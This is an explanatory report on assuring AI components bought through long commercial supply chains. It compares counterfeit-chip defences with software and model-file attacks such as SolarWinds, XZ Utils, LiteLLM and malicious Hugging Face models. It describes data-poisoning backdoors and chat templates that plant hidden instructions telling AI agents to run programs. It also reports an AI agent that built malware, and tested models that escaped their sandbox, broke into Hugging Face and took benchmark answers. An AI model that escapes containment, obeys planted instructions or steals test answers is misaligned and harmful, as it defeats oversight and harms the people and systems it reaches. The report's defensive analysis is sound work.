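# Assuring the reliability of AI components bought from many small commercial suppliers

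## What is being bought, and what a buyer needs to know about it

An AI component is a model, dataset, software library, hosted model service or device containing a model that an organisation buys and builds into a larger system. Armed forces, hospitals and utilities increasingly buy such components from commercial firms, many of them small. Assurance means gathering enough evidence about a component to justify relying on it for a stated job. Buyers of traditional weapons got much of that evidence while the weapon was being designed and built, by sending inspectors to the factory and having their engineers approve the drawings. Buyers of commercial AI usually can't do this because the component is already finished when they get involved.

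### One drone and its suppliers

An army might buy a small drone to find vehicles. The drone carries a camera and a small computer, whose software draws a box round anything in the picture that resembles an armoured vehicle. This drone is a composite example that no firm sells, but engineers do stack software in this way. *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility* (Tzoumas, 2026) describes most of the software layers. Latent AI, which published that white paper, has a commercial interest in the subject because its business is fitting models onto small devices.

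The firm that assembled the drone and signed the army's contract is the prime contractor. It bought the recognition software from a start-up of perhaps twenty people. The start-up is at tier 1 because it sells directly to the prime, its own suppliers are at tier 2, and so on down. The army has a contract only with the prime.

The start-up sells a model, which consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic on them. The program takes the pixels of a photograph, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and outputs the positions of boxes, each with a confidence score. The weights come from training rather than being chosen by hand. In training, a computer runs the model on examples with known answers, measures the error in the output, shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many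 times.

Training a capable model from scratch usually costs more than a start-up can pay, so this one began with a foundation model, a large general model that other firms adapt and resell. Google's OWLv2 is a plausible choice. It has roughly 200 million weights and finds objects from a plain-text description, even kinds of objects it wasn't trained on. The start-up then fine-tuned it, meaning it started from Google's weights and continued the training on a few thousand aerial photographs of vehicles. OWLv2 is itself built on CLIP, an older model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned images from the internet. According to Tzoumas, neither company has published a complete account of where those images came from.

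The start-up paid a labelling company to draw a box round each vehicle in the aerial photographs and name it. If the labellers habitually marked one type of tractor as armoured, fine-tuning will have trained the model to make the same mistake. Open-source libraries such as PyTorch do the model's arithmetic, and they depend on further libraries by other authors. Most of the people who write these libraries have sold nothing to anyone in the supply chain. Without a contract, they belong to no tier in the ordinary sense and have no duty to answer an army's questions. The same is true of Google if the start-up simply downloaded OWLv2.

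The last step is compression. At four bytes each, 200 million weights take up 800 megabytes. Rounding each weight to a single byte, called quantisation, cuts that to 200 megabytes. The start-up does this after fine-tuning, which produces a new file that behaves slightly differently from the old one. Tzoumas concludes that the model a programme office reviews may not be the model that flies.

Some components are sold as hosted access, where the model stays on the seller's computers and the buyer sends it text or images over a network and gets answers back. The buyer has no weights to examine and often knows little about the system behind the service. A drone that has to work through radio jamming cannot depend on hosted access, though mission-planning software at base might.

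Few organisations seem to know their AI supply chain well. In a survey for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford cyber-security centre GCSCC, 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI suppliers. This is weak evidence, because only 18 people from 13 organisations answered.

### Why armed forces buy commercially

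Traditional procurement is slow. New American weapons take an average of 12 years to reach their users, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (December 2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Even shorter purchases are slow compared with AI development. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) compares procurement timelines of two to five years with AI development cycles of months.

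Price matters as much. In 2023 Ukraine was losing an estimated 10,000 drones a month, a rate that a military can sustain only with cheap, mass-produced ones. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has learned from this. It plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a single contest, as Harper (2026) reported in September in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

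Another factor is access to the technology itself, which commercial companies now develop faster than the established arms makers do. This has changed what a military buyer can see. In Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to intelligence work, companies had to open their source code to take part, and the government knew the training data because it supplied the combat footage used to train their algorithms. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Tzoumas that the government has lost much of that visibility with today's largest models, including how companies train them and on what data.

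American policy now pushes buyers further in this direction. On 7 November 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an overhaul of weapons buying and argued that an "85% solution" in soldiers' hands today is better than a perfect one that never leaves testing (Toropin, 2025, *Hegseth outlines new weapons buying priorities in remarks at National War College*). The U.S. Department of War released its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* three days later. The chapter on the industrial base opens with a complaint that the number of prime contractors has fallen from 51 after the Cold War to five. Under the strategy, officials are to consider commercial products by default, deal directly with lower-tier suppliers where that serves the government, lower the barriers for start-ups, and favour items that arrive sooner "even when they do not meet every requirement".

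One of the accompanying memos also calls for at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme. According to *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026), a briefing for the non-profit Aerospace Corporation, programmes must keep both sources through initial production unless the acquisition chief of the military service concerned waives the rule. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), written by lawyers for Inside Government Contracts, says the rule is meant to reduce dependence on one vendor, increase competition and provide spare capacity for wartime.

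The rule can be waived, and it applies only "where affordable and appropriate" (Liang, 2025, *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*), so Bright and colleagues overstate it when they treat it as an outright mandate for AI purchases. A second source, where there is one, protects the army against a supplier that goes bankrupt or doubles its price. But it gives no evidence that either supplier's model works, it adds another unfamiliar firm to examine, and both firms may have fine-tuned the same foundation model.

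The reforms have critics. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Toropin that the big contractors are mostly public companies whose finances and boards outsiders can see, whereas with many newer firms "it's all very opaque". Harrison also warned that a product delivered faster may not do what the buyer wants. Liang writes that the plan rests on untested assumptions, including that competition will fix contracting's other problems. These worries are fair, but GAO found that weaknesses in the old system contributed to billions of dollars of spending on capabilities that did not consistently meet users' needs.

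The push continued in September 2026, when Hegseth wrote a memo asking for a way of buying drones that would deliver "the ability to adapt in combat" rather than any one drone (quoted in Vincent (2026), *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*). A buyer who wants that ability will change components often, and each change brings something new to check. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, is trying to clear the obstacles that stop small firms: lack of access to classified facilities, slow security accreditation, and difficulty getting through military testing. "You know who doesn't care about compliance? Our adversaries," one Pentagon official said at a defence technology conference in September (quoted in Vincent (2026), *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*).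 Some of those obstacles are paperwork, but others are checks that would show the army whether a drone's software is any good.

### Four questions

Nearly every check that a buyer can run on an AI component answers one of these:

1. Is the component what the seller says it is?
2. Has anyone altered it?
3. Does it perform well enough in the buyer's own conditions?
4. Does it contain hidden behaviour?

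A reassuring answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. In 2020 attackers broke into SolarWinds, whose software many governments and corporations used, and inserted malicious code into an update. A customer who asked whether the update really came from SolarWinds would have learned, correctly, that it did, but not that someone had altered it.

Suppose the army can prove that its drone's model has not changed since the start-up finished it, but the start-up trained the model only on photographs of summer fields. In the first snow, the software misses half the vehicles and mistakes barns for vehicles, so it is useless in winter even though the file is intact.

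A model that does well in snow, dust and rain may still ignore any vehicle with a particular mark painted on the roof, because someone planted doctored images in its training data. This is called a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger. Trials would not reveal the backdoor if no vehicle in them carried the mark. Planting images can be cheap. Tzoumas cites a calculation by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that control of 0.01% of one public collection of 400 million images, about 40,000 pictures, would have cost about $60. The calculation does not show that any fielded drone has such a backdoor.

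Finally, even if a specialist could rule out hidden behaviour altogether, the start-up might have been short of money and shipped a smaller and older model than the one in the contract. The file would contain nothing malicious, but the army's test reports would all be for a different model.

### How a model differs from a bolt or a chip

Military buyers have decades of experience with fake electronic parts, but only some of it applies to AI models, which are an unusual kind of part.

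A bolt comes with a drawing that gives its diameter, thread, grade of steel and required load, and an inspector can check all of these with a gauge and a test rig. No one can write an equivalent specification for "recognises armoured vehicles"; if engineers could state the rule completely, they would have programmed it instead of training a model. A contract can demand a score, say 95% on ten thousand test images, but the images the model processes on the battlefield will not be among them. Reading the model's weights does not help either. Jan Ernst, Latent AI's director of AI, told Tzoumas that the alternative is to probe the model and hope the tests are representative. This also makes the "85% solution" harder to judge for a model than for a lorry, because a buyer can tell that a lorry is slow but may not know which 15% a model lacks.

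Bolts vary from one to the next, so inspectors sample a batch. If one bolt in a thousand is cracked and each of 60,000 drones depends on one bolt, about 60 drones are in danger. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a test of one copy is a test of them all, provided that they run on the same hardware. But a flaw in one is also a flaw in all 60,000, and an enemy who finds a paint scheme that fools one drone can use it to fool the whole fleet. Chips fall in between, because a design error repeats in every chip of that design, while manufacturing faults and most fakes turn up one chip at a time.

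An AI model, unlike a bolt, can change after it is fitted. A supplier who replaces its weights to fix one weakness may introduce another, and the seller of a hosted model can do this without sending the buyer anything. Joint guidance issued by three American security agencies in May 2025 therefore calls for fresh verification whenever new data enters a model. But a model that is never updated loses accuracy as the terrain and the enemy's equipment come to differ from those in its training photographs, and its confidence scores can stay high as this happens. Updating is harder for drones, because a drone that transmits for long enough to receive and confirm an update may give away its position.

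One part of the November 2025 reforms is in tension with the points above. Hastings reports that the reforms give the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, among other tasks, the job of validating the interfaces between modules, so that programmes can swap components without requalifying the whole system where safety permits. This works well for bolts, because a bolt of the right thread and grade does the job of the one it replaces. But two vision models can have the same interface, taking in an image and returning a set of boxes, and still differ in which objects they label as tanks, so validating the interface doesn't establish that one can replace the other.

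## How counterfeit electronic parts entered military supplies and how they are caught

A part is counterfeit if someone has misrepresented its identity, age, origin or condition. Even a genuine chip that spent ten years in a discarded computer is counterfeit if someone sells it as new. A counterfeit chip fits the same socket as the chip it is sold as, and it often works for a while.

### From scrapped computer to weapon

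The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012) records a November 2011 hearing at which the committee's chairman, Carl Levin, described how counterfeit parts were made. Electronic waste from the United States and elsewhere went to Chinese cities such as Shantou. Workers there took the circuit boards apart by hand or burned the components off them, washed the chips, sometimes in a dirty river, and dried them on the pavement. They sanded the printed markings off the top of each chip, then hid the scratches under a fresh coating, a step called blacktopping. Finally they printed new markings with modern equipment and packed the chips, which looked new to the naked eye, for sale in the markets of Shenzhen or on the internet.

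The markings give a chip's part number, date of manufacture and grade, so a seller can relabel an ordinary chip as one that withstands extreme heat or cold. A used chip is a risk even if it is the right type. The chip maker Xilinx told the committee that used parts might work at first, but that it could be nearly impossible to predict how much longer they would last.

Old weapons are especially exposed to counterfeit parts. When a technician needs a spare for a system that is 10 or 20 years old, the original maker has often stopped producing it. The remaining stock is with brokers and independent distributors, which resell parts without the maker's authority and often can't trace them to the factory. But parts still in production are also at risk. Of the parts reported in 2025 to ERAI, a company that runs a database of suspect parts, 60% were obsolete and 36% were still active products, according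 to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*.

### The Senate inquiry

Levin's committee asked large defence contractors and testing companies to list the suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. The companies reported about 1,800 cases involving more than a million parts. Committee staff chose about 100 cases and followed the parts back from seller to seller. They traced 70% of the suspect parts in those cases to China, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). Most of the rest came from known resale points for Chinese parts in Canada and Britain.

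One trail began with transistors in Shenzhen and ended in the night-vision and targeting system of the SH-60B, a Navy helicopter:

1. Huajie Electronics, in Shenzhen, sold the transistors to Pivotal Electronics, a British distributor.
2. Pivotal sold them to E-Warehouse, in California.
3. E-Warehouse sold them to Thomson Broadcast, in Massachusetts, in April 2008.
4. Thomson sent them as scrap, among 72 pounds of surplus stock, to Technology Conservation Group (TCG), which both recycles and sells electronics.
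5. TCG sold them as new to Texas Spectrum Electronics in July 2010, because they had arrived in what looked like the original packaging.
6. Texas Spectrum built them into electrical filters and sold the filters to Raytheon.
7. Raytheon fitted three of the filters into night-vision units for the Navy, one of which went to a ship in the Pacific.

Huajie was at tier 6 if Raytheon is counted as the prime contractor. The Navy told the committee that a filter failure could cause the night-vision unit to fail, and that without the unit the helicopter could not use its Hellfire missiles against ships.

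Raytheon learned of the problem only when the committee raised it, although TCG had received a warning earlier. After selling the transistors to Texas Spectrum, TCG offered parts from the same lot to two other customers, and both refused them. A laboratory working for one of these customers identified the parts as suspect counterfeits and told TCG, which did not tell Texas Spectrum. Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name was on the transistors, later told the committee that it had not made them.

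Larger companies were also slow to report suspect parts. In November 2010, a division of L-3 Communications found that memory chips in its cockpit displays were suspect, after the chips' failure rate in its own plant had risen from 8.5% to 27%. It had already installed chips from that lot in more than 500 displays. The Air Force did not learn until September 2011 that its C-27J transport aircraft were affected. Boeing took more than a year and a half to tell the Navy about used parts in ice detectors for the P-8A patrol aircraft, which were discovered when one fell out of its socket. The committee published its final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), in May of that year. According to IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012), the committee concluded that most of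 the 1,800 cases had apparently never been reported to the Pentagon or the criminal authorities.

The 1,800 cases include only those that somebody caught, in what Levin called a slice of the defence industry. The committee's staff chose which 100 to trace, so the 70% figure may not hold for the other 1,700.

### GAO's test purchase

The committee also asked GAO to try buying military-grade parts online, as *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes. GAO invented a company with an owner, employees, a website and an entry in the government's register of contractors, then applied to join three internet platforms where vendors sell such parts. One platform admitted the company without all the documents it had requested, and a second admitted it based on made-up business references. The third rejected it, and none of the three contacted the references.

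GAO then requested quotes, specifying new parts in their original packaging, and 396 vendors replied: 334 in China, 25 in the United States and 37 elsewhere. For each order, GAO picked from the lowest-priced offers the first vendor that gave enough information to complete a purchase. It bought 16 parts this way, from 13 vendors, all in China. The orders were of three kinds:

- Seven were for real parts that were obsolete or rare.
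- Five were for real parts with a date code later than the last date of manufacture.
- Four were for part numbers that do not exist.

None of the 16 parts was legitimate. GAO sent the first twelve to a laboratory, SMT Corp., which judged all of them "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term it uses. The technicians looked for scratches and mismatched colours, wiped the markings with solvents, and checked the surface for signs of sanding under an electron microscope. They X-rayed the parts to see whether the silicon inside was the same size in every sample, and used X-ray fluorescence, which identifies the elements in a material, to check the metal of the connecting pins. Finally, they opened some of the chips to read the markings on the silicon.

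Several parts had pins containing no lead, although the military specification required at least 3%. A strong solvent removed the coating from one chip and exposed traces of another manufacturer's name and a different part number. Another chip was sold as one company's memory chip but contained a competitor's silicon. The worst part failed seven of the nine tests, but one failed only three, so a laboratory that ran just one or two tests might have passed it.

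The last four parts did not need laboratory testing, because no manufacturer had ever made parts with those part numbers. Forty vendors had offered to supply them. GAO also made up a part number that wasn't based on any real one and received an offer for that too, which it did not accept.

SMT had some commercial interest in the outcome, because it competes with brokers to sell electronic parts. However, the manufacturers separately confirmed that several of the date codes were impossible.

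GAO's purchases show that a buyer who shopped by price on these platforms could easily end up with fakes, and that the platforms' own vetting was weak. GAO called its sample nongeneralizable, so it can't be used to estimate how common counterfeits are. Sixteen parts would be too few for a good estimate even if GAO had picked them at random, and it deliberately ordered hard-to-find parts from cheap vendors. No honest vendor could have filled nine of the 16 orders. The other seven were for obsolete or rare parts that a vendor could have supplied, and all seven produced suspect counterfeits. The purchases also can't show that Chinese vendors were worse than others, because GAO bought nothing from the 62 vendors elsewhere.

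### Five defences

Congress responded with a law in December 2011, and the Pentagon turned it into contract rules in DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing regulations. These rules remained in force after the recent overhaul of government purchasing, and the current text, DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, took effect on 1 February 2026.

If a part is in production or in stock at an approved source, contractors must buy it from the original manufacturer, an authorised supplier, or a firm that buys only from those two. If the part is neither in production nor in stock, they may use a supplier they have vetted to industry standards, but they are then responsible for the part's authenticity, and the government may audit their choice. If none of these sources can supply the part, contractors can buy it elsewhere, but they must notify the government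 and have the part inspected, tested and authenticated. They must do the same when they can't confirm that a part is new. Clause 252.246-7008 puts these rules into contracts, including those for commercial products.

Traceability records should follow a part from the manufacturer to the government's acceptance of it, but paper and packaging can mislead, as TCG's original-looking packets did. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies about 90% of the military's repair parts, has therefore tried marking the chips themselves. According to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), DLA was putting a plant-derived mark on about 85,000 high-risk chips a year, which staff could read with a hand scanner. The agency applied the mark after inspecting the chip and its papers, so a counterfeit that passed inspection would have been marked too.

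SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and car industries, publishes the main standards for avoiding and detecting counterfeit electronic parts. AS5553 is for companies that build electronic parts into larger systems, AS6081 is for distributors, and AS6171 sets out the laboratory test methods. A Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, took between a week and a month to test parts and reach a verdict. Opening a chip ruins it, so laboratories open only a few from each lot. Laboratories also vary in quality. NASA officials told GAO that they lacked confidence in outside laboratories, and one prime contractor was sending defective parts to several laboratories to compare their results.

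An electrical test alone isn't enough to catch counterfeits. Akhoundov reports that of the suspect counterfeits ERAI recorded in 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test and only 12% had failed one; the rest presumably came with no electrical result. These figures somewhat exaggerate the weakness of electrical testing, because ERAI classifies a part that fails only an electrical test as "nonconforming" rather than counterfeit. Clones, which are exact copies made from stolen designs, are even harder to catch because they have no sanded surface or old label to find.

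Clause 252.246-7007 requires large contractors to keep a system for detecting counterfeit electronic parts, covering twelve areas from staff training to quarantining suspect parts. The Pentagon can withhold payments from a contractor whose system falls short. The clause applies directly only to contractors under the government's cost accounting standards, generally those with at least $50 million in government contracts, and officials leave it out of contracts reserved for small businesses. But the large contractors must pass the duty on, through a flow-down clause, to every subcontractor that supplies electronic parts, whatever its size.

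Contractors sometimes had trouble passing the detection duty down to their subcontractors. Of seven large contractors that GAO interviewed for its 2016 report, four had met resistance from subcontractors who thought the clause didn't apply to them. Two said there was a larger gap because a prime contractor not subject to the cost accounting standards has no detection duty to pass down, though its suppliers may be just as risky. Some also warned that commercial suppliers, for whom the government is a minor customer, might stop selling to it rather than take on the paperwork.

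Contractors under the clause must report suspect parts within 60 days to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a shared database of faulty and suspect parts. A report from TCG would have helped Texas Spectrum if TCG had filed it before the filters reached Raytheon. According to the Federal Register (2019), participation in GIDEP was largely voluntary until a wider federal rule that year required contractors to report major defects of all kinds. The rule has exceptions, such as when a contractor has confirmed that the supplier sold the item to nobody else (Inside Government Contracts, *New FAR Rule Expands Counterfeit Reporting Obligations*, 2019).

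### Who pays for replacing a fake

In 2010, the Missile Defense Agency learned that computers for its THAAD missiles contained suspect memory chips. The repair cost taxpayers nearly $2.7 million. Levin wanted contractors to pay such costs so that they would have a reason to look harder for counterfeits.

The rule now does this by default. Under *Costs related to counterfeit electronic parts and suspect counterfeit electronic parts*, a contractor can't charge the government for counterfeit parts or for the work of replacing them unless it meets three conditions:

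- The Pentagon has reviewed and approved its detection system.
- The government supplied the parts, or the contractor bought them in line with the sourcing clause.
- The contractor found the problem by testing, through a GIDEP alert or by other means, and gave written notice within 60 days to the contracting officer and, with narrow exceptions, to GIDEP.

Reporting is only one of the conditions for this exception. The exception used to cover only parts that the government had supplied. The present version dates from 30 August 2016, according to the Federal Register (2016).

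The incentive to report counterfeits works best for careful companies. A contractor that followed the sourcing rules can recover its costs if it promptly reports a fake it discovers, but not if it stays silent. A contractor that bought from an unapproved broker must cover the costs whether or not it reports, so it has a legal duty to report but no financial reason to.

### Whether the defences worked

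GIDEP received 526 reports of suspect counterfeits in the fiscal years 2011 to 2015, and the yearly number fell by 84% over that time. GAO's 2016 report breaks them down by who sent them in:

| Fiscal year | All reports | Independent distributors and test laboratories | Original equipment manufacturers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 261 | 224 | 27 | 10 |
| 2012 | 126 | 15 | 76 | 35 |
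| 2013 | 52 | 16 | 26 | 10 |
| 2014 | 44 | 10 | 25 | 9 |
| 2015 | 43 | 14 | 24 | 5 |

Defence agencies and contractors told GAO that they were seeing fewer fakes, partly because they had become stricter about which distributors they used. The table is poor evidence for this, though it may be true. Early in fiscal 2011, GIDEP held an amnesty during which companies could report a part without naming the supplier. Officials said this temporarily raised the numbers, mostly through distributors that have reported little since. Equipment manufacturers' numbers changed little between 2011, when they sent 27 reports, and 2015, when they sent 24, apart from a peak in 2012, when Congress was paying attention and contractors were searching their stockrooms.

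There is also good evidence that many cases went unreported. DLA filed only nine reports in five years. It often didn't call a part counterfeit until a criminal investigation had confirmed it, which could take five to seven years. Of 268 reports labelled suspect counterfeit in a separate Navy-run database, GAO could clearly match only ten to a GIDEP report. Some contractors feared that a supplier would sue them if a part they reported turned out to be genuine. ERAI, which keeps the reporter's name confidential, collected more than 4,000 reports between 2011 and 2015, over seven times GIDEP's total. However, ERAI also covers civilian industry, and GAO did not check its data.

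GAO has since marked all four of its recommendations as implemented, three of them because of an instruction the Pentagon issued in August 2022. The Pentagon now has procedures for overseeing reports, but we can't tell from this whether agencies report more.

ERAI recorded 1,055 parts in 2024, its highest total since 2015 (Akhoundov, *2024 Annual Report*), and 748 in 2025, a 29.1% fall. But the 2024 total included a batch of 248 counterfeit fan assemblies reported by the US government. Without that batch, the total rose 3% in 2024 and fell 7.4% in 2025. About 31% of the 2025 parts were only nonconforming, with no finding that anyone had faked them. More than 60% of that year's reports came from outside the United States, so the figures are weak evidence about American weapons in particular.

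This evidence cannot show whether the share of counterfeits in military supplies has gone up or down. That would require testing a random sample of parts from the Pentagon's own stores, which neither GIDEP nor ERAI does. Under the sourcing rule, contractors should avoid independent distributors when they can. This rule has the best support of the five defences, because independent distributors made up 88% of the suppliers named in GIDEP reports.

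### What carries over to AI

All the chip tests apply directly to the physical computer in the previous section's drone. Some of the methods transfer better than others to the model running on that computer.

The rule of buying from the original source partly applies to AI models. The start-up should get OWLv2 from Google's own release, not from a stranger's copy. But the rule works for chips because the original maker is usually an established manufacturer with its own quality control. The original maker of the drone's fine-tuned model is the start-up, which the army knows little about. Buying directly from the start-up would confirm where the model came from but give the army little reason to trust it.

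Traceability can also be applied to AI models, but a list of who held the product, which is enough for a chip that should reach the buyer unchanged, is not enough for a model. Models change along the way, so the record also has to include who changed them and how. Passing this record-keeping duty down the supply chain may be harder than it was with chips. A large AI developer that earns little from the armed forces can refuse, and one that gives its model away may have no contract to which the requirement could be added.

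GAO's test purchase may be the most useful idea, and the one that needs the least cooperation from sellers. An army could use an invented company to order a start-up's product as an ordinary customer, then compare it with what the start-up delivered to the army. It could also ask a reseller for a version of a model that the developer never released, and see whether the reseller supplies one. This would help catch models sold under another name. As with GAO's purchases, a few orders can show that a fraud is possible, but not how common it is.

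Laboratories catch fake chips by physical inspection, which finds sanding marks, wrong metals and old labels under new paint, and a copied file has none of these. A buyer with a genuine copy of the same file can check a file more easily than a chip, because a computer can compare every byte in seconds. But the start-up's model is unique, so the only reference copy is the start-up's own. Compressing the model again for a new device may also legitimately change almost every byte. With hosted access, the buyer has no file to compare.

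## Attacks through software and model files, and checks on where files come from

Attackers who work through software often get their own code into a genuine product, which the real maker then delivers to every customer. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack. Unlike a counterfeit chip, the compromised product doesn't have to be sold under a false description. An attack can enter an AI component through the ordinary software that runs the model or through the files that hold the model itself.

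### SolarWinds and a compromised build system

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. Its developers write human-readable source code, and a build system compiles that code into the machine instructions that customers install. The company then adds a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that a file came from the holder of a given key and has not changed since signing.

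In 2019 attackers got into SolarWinds's network. The US government later confirmed that they were Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). An October 2019 update to Orion carried their test code, and by February 2020 they had a tool running in the build system, according to Krebs on Security (2021). When a build of Orion started, the tool replaced some of the source files with altered ones just before compilation. It also included checks to prevent build errors, which might have alerted the developers. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update.

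GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) reports SolarWinds' estimate that nearly 18,000 of its customers received a compromised update. The attackers then spied on a smaller number of valuable customers, including federal agencies. The campaign came to light only after FireEye, a security company, detected intruders in its own network in November 2020. The update's signature was valid throughout, and customers who installed updates promptly, as security advisers recommend, got the malicious code sooner.

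### XZ Utils and a patient volunteer

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 software packages used it on Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it as a hobby.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Other accounts, probably run by the same person or group, pressured Collin, who replied that Jia Tan would have a bigger role in future (*On the critical path to implant backdoors*, 2024). In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) used the project's public records to reconstruct what happened next. From 2022 Jia Tan had permission to change the code, and by 2023 was doing most of the maintenance. In early 2024 Jia Tan published two releases containing hidden code that would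 have let the holder of a particular secret key take control of many Linux servers over the internet.

Most of the hidden code was in the public source, disguised as test data. The script that switched it on was only in the release packages that Linux distributors download. Release packages normally differ a little from the public source, so this difference did not seem suspicious.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the attack by luck when he noticed that remote log-ins were using too much processor time. In his test they took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He made the attack public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). By then the bad releases had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the hidden code. Collin then had to review almost three years of Jia Tan's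 contributions, eight of which turned out to be malicious.

Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, who compromised an honest company's machine, Jia Tan was a dishonest maintainer with real authority over XZ. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) concludes that no signature check at installation could have rejected the XZ release, because a trusted maintainer had signed it. The paper suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each release, which helps only if the extra signers inspect it. Such a person is also hard to spot early because, as Przymus and Durieux note, enthusiastic volunteers show the same warning signs, such as fast-growing expertise and a great deal of donated time. The twenty-person start-up behind the drone's software can't investigate every author of every library PyTorch depends on.

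### LiteLLM, an AI library

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program send requests to many AI models in the same way. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry from which developers install Python software. One of them ran a password-stealing program every time Python started, according to a report that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. The malware stole the keys to cloud accounts and servers.

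LiteLLM's public source code contained no malicious code. Security firms found that the attackers had gained the ability to publish packages and added their code at that stage (VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials*). LiteLLM's team thinks the attackers gained this access through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a program developers use to scan software for security flaws.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines. That summary is AI-generated and gives no count of organisations that lost credentials. Developers noticed the attack because a bug in the malware crashed their machines (Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*). A buyer's routine check of the software did not raise the alarm in any of these three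 attacks.

### Why opening a model can run a program

A model file ought to contain only numbers, but some formats can also hold instructions that run code. Many PyTorch models have come as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can call other Python functions, so whoever made the file can choose what runs on the computer of anyone who loads it. The code runs during loading, before the model has processed any images.

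A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loading program to execute. It opens with a table that gives the name, size and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights themselves, which the program copies into memory. The program also rejects any file that the declared blocks do not fill exactly, so extra data cannot be added at the end. PyTorch has also reduced the danger of pickle files by blocking instructions of this kind by default since version 2.6.

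Other files in a model download can be unsafe even when the weights file is safe. A model usually comes in a folder, called a repository, that also holds settings and sometimes Python programs the model needs to run. Common loading software runs these programs only if the user switches on an option to trust them. Many language models also come with a chat template, a small program that turns the user's message into the exact text the model receives. The drone's vision model has no chat template, but a mission-planning assistant at base would.

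GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer, stores the chat template inside the model file. GGUF loaders also ignore anything after the last block of weights, so a file can carry a hidden program without affecting how the model runs.

### Malicious models found in November 2026

Attackers have exploited both weaknesses on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the website of the security project Malspark, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan, on 26 November, found five malicious models from two publishers, with 2,428 downloads in total.

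In the larger campaign, Mir2k, the publisher first uploaded two models with a remote-control program for Windows hidden after the weights, where nothing would start it. Days later the publisher rewrote the chat templates so that the models began their answers with a command for the user to run, which would have unpacked and started the hidden program. A buyer who tried the models in the first few days would have seen nothing wrong.

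When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the other publisher's template added a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a program. The user never saw this instruction. The effect is much like that of a backdoor in a model's weights, but the trigger is in readable text, where a scanner can find it.

Düzgün puts the number of victims at more than 2,400 in the title, but the data don't support that figure. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and a Mir2k user also had to run the command to be affected. Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, which is a minimum because a scan detects only the tricks it is designed to detect.

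Two days earlier, the security firm JFrog had caught a different kind of attack, described in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A new account published what looked like a version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, but the files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program could start through Python code in the repository, pickle files, or the chat template. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. During the test, the agent ran the program on its own machine and published its own keys.

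Five hours later the same account published a second model, which had no weights, only the malicious code and settings. Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no victims. A user with a current version of PyTorch, the usual restricted template software and the trust option switched off would have been safe from all three methods.

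### The breach of Hugging Face

Anyone who downloads a model from Hugging Face also depends on the site's security. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the break-in. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, after reducing the models' usual refusals.

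The test environment had no direct internet access. The models could use the network only to install software packages from an internal server, which kept copies from the public registries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, broke in, and took them from its production database.

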